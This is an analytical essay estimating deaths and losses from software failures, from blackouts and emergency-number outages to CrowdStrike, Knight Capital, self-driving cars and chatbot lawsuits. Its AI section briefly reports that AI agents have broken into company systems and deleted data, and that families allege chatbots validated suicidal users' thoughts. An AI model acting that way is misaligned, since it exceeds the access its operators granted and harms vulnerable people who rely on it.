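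| Cause of death | Estimated increase | 95% confidence interval | Excess deaths | Deaths normally expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 122% | 28% to 287% | 12 | About 10 |
| All other causes | 25% | 12% to 41% | 78 | About 310 |

The last column follows from the two estimates, since 12 is 122% of about 10. Applying the confidence intervals to these numbers gives roughly 40 to 150 excess deaths in total. This range is a little too wide, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction, but even its lower end is more than six times the official count.

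Heart and circulatory conditions accounted for 38 of the excess deaths, respiratory conditions for three and other illnesses for 37. The data can't show how the blackout caused any particular death, but likely factors include failed lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies, all mentioned in *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review that discusses the study. The review also says that people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable.

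Medical equipment at home also stopped working. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found a significant increase in emergency calls and hospital visits that they attributed to failed respiratory devices. Since only three of the excess deaths were respiratory, most of these patients probably reached help in time. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* cites a survey, published in 2022, which found that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

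### How far to trust an excess

An estimate of excess deaths during a blackout includes deaths from anything else unusual that happened on the same days. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, criticise models that simply mark certain days as blackout days, because these models are fitted to few such days and attributing the extra deaths to the blackout requires strong justification. Their criticism applies to the New York study, which relied on two days. But about 320 deaths were expected over those two days, and chance alone would typically change that total by about 18. An excess of 90 is five times as large, and the model had already accounted for the weather.

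Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly elevated for the rest of August. This counts against another objection, that the blackout may have killed people who would have died within days anyway. If it had, deaths should have fallen below normal soon afterwards.

The evidence from Spain and Portugal is weaker. Both countries lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained their model on deaths from 2010 to 2024, predicted how many people would have died without the blackout, and compared this with the actual number of deaths. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, while officials confirmed seven. Over a full week, the estimate fell to 72, and the range included zero. They could not detect an effect in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power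 outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier, similar estimate of 147 for Spain, but its range ran from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more.

Deaths in Spain rose by 2.4%, compared with 28% in New York. The mild spring weather may explain part of the difference. Results from other outages also vary. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found little effect on mortality. But *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, which examined Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, found that losing power was associated with about 25% more deaths within seven days. The Florida result is especially useful because it separates the effect of losing power from that of the hurricane, which hit both homes that lost power and homes that kept it.

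The New York estimate is therefore believable, but its 28% increase may not hold for other blackouts, or even for the rest of this one. The city had about eight million of the 50 million people affected, so at the same rate the whole blackout would have caused about 560 deaths, more than the two 737 MAX crashes combined. The true number could be much lower, because few other places depended so heavily on lifts and underground trains, although some were without power for longer.

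### The Optus failure of September 2025

Unlike a blackout, which endangers people in many ways, the failure of an emergency number endangers only those who need to call it. At half past midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, began upgrading a firewall, which filters network traffic. Engineers should have rerouted traffic before isolating the firewall. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and that Nokia then chose and approved a procedure that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls.

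Calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, began to fail in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Ordinary calls mostly still worked, as the Geraldton Guardian's *Optus triple 0 failure* notes, so few customers would have noticed anything wrong.

As another safeguard, a phone that cannot make an emergency call on its own network should "camp on" to a competitor's network and call from there. According to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, Kerry Schott found in an independent review that phones had failed to complete emergency calls this way, and called the problem "most troubling". Optus has begun to investigate how phones behave, starting with Apple and Samsung models. A plausible explanation is that a phone looks for another network when its own disappears, and the Optus network had not disappeared.

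The outage lasted almost 14 hours, and ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call. About 75% of the calls, or roughly 450, failed, but Optus initially reported far fewer. James Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, told senators that the company notified the government at 2:45 that afternoon and reported seven minutes later that it had fixed the problem and that up to ten calls were affected (*Senate Estimates Opening Statement*).

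The reported number of deaths, by contrast, fell. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Chisholm told the senators there were three, and reports on the Schott review in December gave two. RNZ states that the outage "resulted in" these deaths, while Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) describes them only as "related to" calls that did not connect. The weaker wording is safer because a failed call followed by a death doesn't show that an ambulance would have arrived in time to save the person.

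The Schott review found that no single technical fault caused the calls to fail. It identified at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia. Some engineers had missed the meetings where they should have assessed the work, and the company had rated the upgrade as low risk. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an article on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, objects that the review did not attempt the "blameless" approach that technology companies at least claim to follow. The complaint is fair, because a list of mistakes doesn't explain why so many people made them on one job.

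Optus had also suffered a major outage in November 2023. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Review into the Optus outage of 8 November 2023*, the government then accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one for a "custodian" to oversee the whole Triple Zero service. Less than two years later, hundreds of emergency calls failed again.

The 2025 failure is a borderline software accident. The firewall may have worked as designed, and the main error was in the procedure for upgrading it. The stronger reason to include the case is that phones did not switch networks when they should have, which suggests a fault in their software or its requirements.

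### Eleven million people and no known death

A much larger failure in the United States in April 2014 caused no known deaths. More than 11 million people in seven states lost access to 911, the American emergency number, for up to six hours. Software at a routing centre in Colorado assigned each emergency call an identifying number, up to a preset limit. When it reached that limit, the centre stopped directing calls. The error resembles the one in the Therac-25, where a one-byte counter disabled a safety check. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, found that more than 6,600 calls had failed.

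If two of about 450 failed calls in Australia preceded a death linked to the outage, the rate was about one in 225, and 6,600 failed calls would lead to about 29 deaths. Even if bad luck made the Australian rate five times too high, we would still expect about six. Part of the gap between these estimates and the lack of any known death must come from people who called repeatedly, since each attempt counts as a failed call. The American outage was also shorter and happened overnight. But some deaths may well have gone unnoticed, since having no known death is weak evidence that nobody died unless someone has traced the callers.

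Both tolls are small mainly because few people need an ambulance, the police or the fire service in any given hour. Fewer than one in 1,600 of the 11 million Americans who lost the service tried to use it. In the earlier breakdown of deaths, the people exposed are those who had an emergency during the outage, not all customers. Many of those emergencies are not fatal even if help comes late.

People also find other ways to get help. A caller in Adelaide could borrow a neighbour's phone on another network or drive to a hospital. Changing phones was less useful in the American outage, because the fault was in the centre that routed the calls, but people could still try a local police station's ordinary number. These alternatives least help someone who is alone and unable to move, and that person is also the least likely to report the failed call later.

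Counting excess deaths was informative in New York, but it would not detect two deaths in Australia. In a region where 100 people die on an ordinary day, chance typically changes the number by about ten. Death certificates do not record failed calls, so the best evidence is probably the telephone company's list of them. Investigators can contact each caller on the list and find out what happened, which nobody could do for the millions of people in the 2003 blackout. But the list can't include anyone who collapsed before dialling, or whose family had already given up on the phone and set off for the hospital.

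## The CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital's trading loss

Office computers and trading servers don't control physical machinery, so their software failures mostly harm businesses. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and companies lost money because they couldn't use them. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because one of its computers kept sending orders when it should have stopped.

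### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a serious error halts the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, in configuration files that contain data and no program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crashes:

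1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new category of pattern. Its definition listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Until July, every pattern in this category had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a pattern that required something specific in the 21st field. The program that checked new files before release approved it, because that program relied on the definition and assumed there would be 21 values.
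4. Falcon tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. This is called an out-of-bounds read. Falcon treated whatever lay beyond the end of the list as a memory address, the address was invalid, and Windows halted.

The mismatch had been on customers' machines for about five months without causing trouble. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases on the new category, but all of them used a wildcard in the 21st field, so none could expose the error. Falcon also didn't check whether the entry it was about to read existed. CrowdStrike added that check six days after the crashes.

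The CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million devices, according to *CrowdStrike Disruption*, an article for insurance actuaries (Cappelletti, 2024). The devices failed together because they all received the same file on the same morning, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX's sensors failed one at a time. CrowdStrike could have spread the failures out by releasing the file in stages, as it now does. If it had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, giving the company a reason to stop the release.

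### Repairing machines that could not start

CrowdStrike replaced the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received the faulty version, but it did not fix most of those that had already crashed. When such a machine restarted, Falcon read the faulty file again and the machine crashed before it could download the new one. This happened because Falcon loads early in the startup process so that it can catch malicious software that also tries to start early.

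Somebody therefore had to repair each computer separately. The usual method was to start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, delete the file and restart. Many companies had encrypted their disks, so each machine also needed its own recovery key. Cappelletti, who had taken that Friday off, found on Monday that his work computer would not start, and he needed help over the telephone to fix it. Switching it off on Thursday evening would have prevented the problem. By 29 July, ten days after the crashes, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again, which is within the normal weekly variation.

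Most of the cost probably came from employees waiting for repairs rather than from the repairs. Suppose that each of the 8.5 million machines took a technician half an hour to fix and left one employee idle for eight hours, and that an hour of either person's time was worth $50. The loss would be only $425 per machine but $3.6 billion in total, with about $210 million from repairs and $3.4 billion from idle time. The times and hourly value are invented for illustration.

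### What the $5.4 billion includes

The best-known loss estimate comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers the direct financial losses of every company except Microsoft in the Fortune 500, the 500 American companies with the highest revenue.

| Sector | Estimated loss | Share of total |
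|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1.94 billion | 36% |
| Banking | $1.15 billion | 21% |
| Airlines | $0.86 billion | 16% |
| Manufacturing | $0.04 billion | 1% |
| All others | $1.43 billion | 26% |

The losses depended much more on how a company used its computers than on its size. The six airlines lost 1.7 days' revenue, while manufacturers as a group lost about six minutes' worth. A factory may be able to keep running while some of its office computers are down, but an airline has trouble flying passengers it can't check in.

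Parametrix's press release misleadingly gives an average loss of $44 million "per Fortune 500 company". Parametrix's full analysis, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, counts 124 affected companies, and $5.4 billion divided by 124 is about $44 million. The average across all 499 companies is $11 million.

The estimate excludes smaller American companies and every company based in another country, although the outage was worldwide. It also excludes what Parametrix calls ripple effects, such as the losses of a business that had no faulty computers but depended on a supplier that did, and it puts no value on stranded passengers' time. Parametrix published the estimate on 24 July, when Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights, so some of the losses had yet to happen.

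On the other hand, the estimate may be too high because it may count delayed revenue as lost. A shopper who can't pay on Friday may come back on Saturday, and a hospital that postpones an operation will usually perform and charge for it a few weeks later. Parametrix does not mention subtracting such revenue, and it publishes its model's results without the formula. If companies later recovered a third of the estimated loss, the Fortune 500's actual loss would be $3.6 billion.

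Parametrix also estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of the loss, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. It based this range on past studies, not on claims made after the outage. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it has something to gain from announcing that an outage was very expensive and mostly uninsured. This is a good reason to want an independent estimate, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

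The rating agency Fitch made a preliminary estimate of insured losses worldwide, which Cappelletti reads as $5 billion to $9 billion. Insured losses alone would then be about as large as Parametrix's $5.4 billion total for the Fortune 500, or larger. If insurance covered 10 to 20% of losses everywhere, Fitch's figure would imply a worldwide total of $25 billion to $90 billion. Parametrix believes that small companies often have more business interruption insurance than they need, so the insured share could be higher outside the Fortune 500. But Cappelletti explains that some cyber policies cover only malicious acts, and that business interruption policies typically exclude the first four to 12 hours, while a solution was public within 12 hours. Fitch's early figure was therefore probably too high. The worldwide direct loss may well have exceeded $5.4 billion, because Parametrix's total leaves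 out so many companies, but neither estimate is reliable enough to show by how much.

Delta's claim that it lost $500 million is a partial check on Parametrix's airline total. It would leave $360 million for the other five airlines, or an average of $72 million each. Delta took longer to recover than its competitors, so it may have lost seven times as much as each of them, but it was also preparing to sue CrowdStrike and Microsoft and had no reason to choose a low number. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to Delta to less than $10 million. It offered its customers about $60 million in credits in total, roughly 1% of Parametrix's overall estimate. Boeing paid airlines billions for the MAX grounding, but CrowdStrike's customers seem to have borne most of this loss themselves, at least at first.

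The outage was also less widespread than its dollar losses might suggest. More than half of the Fortune 500 used CrowdStrike, but only a quarter suffered disruption. Of the roughly 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors, 700 reported a service interruption that day, compared with about 300 on an ordinary workday. Earlier outages at cloud providers had affected more than 1,000. The faulty file crashed only Windows, and technology companies mostly run their cloud servers on Linux. If they had used Windows as much as airlines did, the disruption would have spread much further.

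### Hospitals on 19 July

Health care had the largest estimated loss, and it is also where a stopped computer is most likely to injure someone. A study published in JAMA Network Open in 2025 estimated how many hospitals the outage affected. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, the researchers sent requests at regular intervals to hospital systems connected to the public internet, including the connections through which programs exchange medical records, and recorded which ones stopped responding. They found that at least 759 American hospitals had disruptions. More than a fifth of the outages they observed involved patient-facing services.

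This method can cover hundreds of hospitals without relying on them to report problems, but it only detects whether a server answers. It cannot detect a crashed computer at a nurses' station, because that computer does not accept requests from the internet, so the study may have missed some affected hospitals entirely. At other hospitals, the server that stopped answering may have had little to do with treatment. Some failures may also have had a different cause, since part of Microsoft's Azure cloud had failed in the central United States the day before. The main limitation is that the study had no information about patients, so it shows that the outage reached hospitals on a large scale but not whether patients were harmed.

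Hospitals switch to paper when their computers fail. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that clinicians at this large hospital group write down patients' information during outages, and that staff rushed to update the electronic records after the CrowdStrike outage ended. Paper works reasonably well for recording what a nurse has just done, but it is much less useful for finding out what someone else did last week, because that information is in the computer. A hospital can probably manage for a few hours on what staff remember and patients can tell them, but this becomes harder as the outage goes on and new staff come on duty.

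### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

The best evidence on longer outages comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. A hospital that has lost its records and scanners faces many of the same problems whether the cause is an attack or an accident, although deaths caused by deliberate attacks do not belong in a count of software accidents.

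McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack, since neither the patients nor the hospital could have planned around it. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers subtracted the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack:

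*effect = (death rate during the attack − death rate before it, at attacked hospitals) − (the same difference at other hospitals)*

The in-hospital death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%, relative to other hospitals in the same state. This result was borderline significant, since chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. The abstract of the version published in 2026, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives a range of 34 to 38%.

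Other results in the working paper fit the idea that losing the computers caused these deaths. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, where hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care, the increase was 36 to 55%. Revenue from outpatient imaging, such as X-rays and scans, fell by 44% in the first week, which suggests that doctors treated some patients without images they would normally have had.

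However, the researchers found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. If that measure includes people who died in hospital, as its definition suggests, the attacks may partly have changed when or where patients died. Some may have died a few weeks earlier, and others may have died in hospital because the disruption delayed their transfer home or to a hospice. The total number of lives lost is therefore less certain than the rise in hospital deaths.

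According to SecureWorld (2024), the research implies that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. That range matches the two percentage-point estimates if about 5,500 Medicare patients were in the hospitals when the attacks began, because 0.77% of 5,500 is 42 and 1.2% is 66. Patients with other insurance would add to the total, but 42 to 67 deaths in 163 hospitals is only about one for every two and a half to four hospitals.

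These figures allow a very rough guess about the CrowdStrike outage, which affected more than four times as many hospitals in one day as ransomware had in six years. At ransomware's rate of deaths per hospital, the 759 affected hospitals would have had 200 to 310 extra deaths. But hospitals hit by ransomware took two to three weeks to return to normal patient numbers. If the typical hospital lost one day to CrowdStrike instead of 14, and harm is proportional to time, the estimate falls to between 14 and 22. Many of the 759 lost only a few services, which would lower it further. The true number could be zero, but it could also be 20, since one extra death for every 38 hospitals would go unnoticed unless someone looked for it.

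Hospital outages caused by ransomware and by faulty updates may not be comparable, partly because neighbouring hospitals can take in patients during a ransomware attack. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients at the affected hospital fell by 17 to 25%, but nearby hospitals took in most of the patients it lost, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at those hospitals. The same seems to have happened in Britain in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware infected part of the National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% a day, while activity across the service did not change significantly. A faulty update, however, can disable several hospitals in the same city at once, so ambulances may have no better hospital to take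 patients to.

A separate British analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, reports that hospitals hit harder by WannaCry also had a higher mortality index in 2017. This was a side result of a study about something else, and it does not prove that the attack harmed patients, because hospitals with old, vulnerable computers may have had other weaknesses that raised their death rates.

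Case studies are more useful for identifying which patients are in danger. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with Reddit posts, and found 316 distinct harms. The studies measured things too different to combine into one estimate. The patients most at risk were people with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries, for whom minutes matter, and people whose treatment depends heavily on digital systems, such as those with cancer or diabetes. The review also cites a 2024 attack in the United Kingdom that reportedly led to 170 incidents of harm and one confirmed death. An outage of a few hours could kill someone with a stroke but would rarely kill someone waiting for chemotherapy, so the mix of victims should change as an outage gets longer.

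### Old code on Knight's eighth server

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received large "parent" orders and divided them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to some old code in SMARS called Power Peg:

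1. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
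4. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag switched on. Seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

SMARS made more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders, an average of nearly 1,500 trades per second. When it stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their value, partly because its own orders had moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

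Traders on the other side of these transactions gained some of what Knight lost. The SEC notes that the error gave some people in the market worse prices and others better ones. Knight's $460 million loss therefore overstates the loss to the economy. By contrast, nobody gained the hours that aircraft and employees sat idle during the CrowdStrike outage.

### No step between the order and the trade

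Knight's employees had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from, and the trades did not need their approval.

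The main difference from the false missile warnings is that each of Knight's orders took effect as soon as an exchange matched it with another trader's. In 1980, the two or three minutes that officers took to spot the error did no harm. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even if its staff had spotted the problem as quickly, the firm would already have lost $20 million to $30 million.

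An automatic limit could have stopped the orders faster than a person could. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in about one second. If SMARS had stopped there, a 7% loss would have been about $140,000. Like the Therac-20's protective circuits, such a limit would work whatever error had caused the problem. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal business, because the account held positions from several sources, but even a $100 million limit would have prevented most of the loss.

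Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting SMARS from the market. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so they began to make the same error as the eighth.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise. NORAD's 1979 alarm had a similar origin. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. After the larger loss, it paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The SEC thought a check of the installation by a second technician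 might have prevented the loss.

### When stopping is safe

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a failure without hurting anyone. A trading firm can reach one by stopping trading. Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting SMARS for the morning, but far less than $460 million. An airliner at the gate is in a safe state if it stays there. The CrowdStrike outage led airlines to cancel thousands of flights, stranding passengers in terminals, where delays are expensive and unpleasant but seldom dangerous. In terms of the earlier breakdown of deaths, the outage exposed an enormous number of people, but the chance that exposure would kill any one of them was close to zero.

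The crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed could not stop in mid-air and wait for a technician, and neither can a patient on an operating table. The fault in those two aircraft killed 346 people, while the CrowdStrike fault affected 8.5 million computers and mostly caused queues. The number of machines that fail is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths.

Stopping is also safe only for as long as people can do without the service. Banks can delay most payments for a day, and hospitals can use paper for a few hours, but the ransomware studies suggest that patients begin to die when hospital outages last longer. An emergency number may have no safe interval, as the failed calls in Australia showed. Cappelletti notes that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted at least one American 911 line.

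Cappelletti does not consider the July 2024 outage a worst case, because the repair was fairly quick. He asks what would happen if a worldwide failure had no quick fix, or if it disabled power plants or the safety systems that cool machinery. Some of that machinery remains dangerous even when switched off. A nuclear reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to keep working.

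## AI accidents so far: vehicles, chatbots and software agents

MCAS and Power Peg followed rules that programmers had written, so investigators could find the instruction or requirement that was wrong. An AI system learns most of its behaviour from examples, so there is often no such instruction to find. The strict definition of a software fault is hard to apply because nobody wrote a detailed specification for the system to violate. The broad definition is easier to apply because investigators can still ask whether the system's behaviour contributed to the harm.

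So far, AI has harmed people in much the same way as older software. Deaths involving cars are the best documented, because the software controls a machine with people in and around it. Families have blamed chatbots for suicides and other deaths, but these claims are still largely untested in court. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers without a person approving each step, have broken into companies' systems and deleted data, but nobody has linked a death to them.

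### Cars in use and cars at fault

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or vehicles with driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. IIHS (2026), the insurance industry's road-safety institute, describes this as the only national reporting requirement of its kind.

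Espeland (2026), an analyst at NHTSA, counted 1,493 crashes of self-driving vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025, about one a day. In each, the system had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical report. In September 2026, another car ran into the back of a Waymo driverless taxi waiting at a red light in Atlanta.

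The count can't be turned into a crash rate either, because the reports don't include the distance driven. Comparisons between years will also be unreliable, because NHTSA has since set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes, according to a Federal Register notice. The number of reports could therefore fall even if the cars don't improve.

So few people have died in these accidents that each death can be examined individually. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's built-in emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving,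 much as AECL had left the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

The driver has even more responsibility in a car with driver assistance. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that ended in 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people. The deaths count as software-related under the broad definition used here, because NHTSA faulted Tesla's design for doing too little to keep drivers attentive while letting them use Autopilot so freely. A stricter definition would exclude all 14 as the drivers' fault.

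In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and driven through a junction. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, most of it punitive.

Waymo's cars have no driver, so their record is better evidence about the software. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. The Waymo was in use but plainly not at fault. The company reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would be about 1.5 deaths over that distance. City streets have fewer deaths per mile than country roads, so a fair comparison would give a lower number.

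A record of one or two deaths, or none, therefore can't settle whether such cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The calculation is roughly:

*chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)*

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing no deaths falls to 5% after 275 million miles. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates can show sooner whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's own studies found that its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths too, but this is an inference from less serious crashes.

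AI accidents, too, seem to have caused large financial losses but few deaths. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived, but pulling over, normally the safe response, made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its taxi service after spending more than $10 billion. The accident doesn't explain the whole loss, since the company also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

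### A shared fault in 2,895 taxis

Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they can share a fault. During the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that several Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses. The company recalled the software in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

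According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents took place after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the new software. These incidents show that the repair was incomplete, but it could still have lowered the incident rate, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before it. For example, if there were ten incidents a month for three months before the repair and five a month for nine school months afterwards, 45 of the 75 incidents would have come after the repair even though it had halved the rate.

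In at least one case a person made the decisive mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings about an incident in Austin that January. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB is separately investigating a Waymo that braked but still hit a child running across a street in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

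As with the MAX, the fault needs a separate trigger, here a stopped school bus, so accidents should happen one at a time, and each endangers only a few people. But one trigger can also affect many cars at once. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in the road at about the same time. The danger then comes more from blocked streets than from any one car, especially if an ambulance needs to get through.

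### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

A chatbot cannot act physically, so it can contribute to a death only through what a person does after reading its replies. By October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, and separate suits from the attorneys general of eight states. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has found the allegations to be true.

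The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a suit by a man who claims ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. He is alive, and prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. The article also covers a murder and suicide in Connecticut, a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University, and the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Three other suits concern the deaths of Mathias Habib and Bowen Wan, both discussed below, and of a woman whose mother's lawsuit is described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

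These cases involve eight deaths. Another person deliberately killed three of the victims, so five deaths could count as software accidents if the allegations are true. That count covers only these reports, and the total in the lawsuits must be higher.

A family usually has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. This is difficult because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT, while his parents point to chat logs in which, they say, ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Logs are better evidence than investigators have in most suicides because they record what the person read and when, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

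In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths in those cases.

The closest case to an official finding is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his family, police found no history of mental illness and identified long philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. This account comes from the family, and the police could not easily have ruled out other causes, but it is still stronger evidence than his use of ChatGPT alone.

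The fact that someone used ChatGPT shortly before dying by suicide proves little on its own. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and about nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would have used it shortly before.

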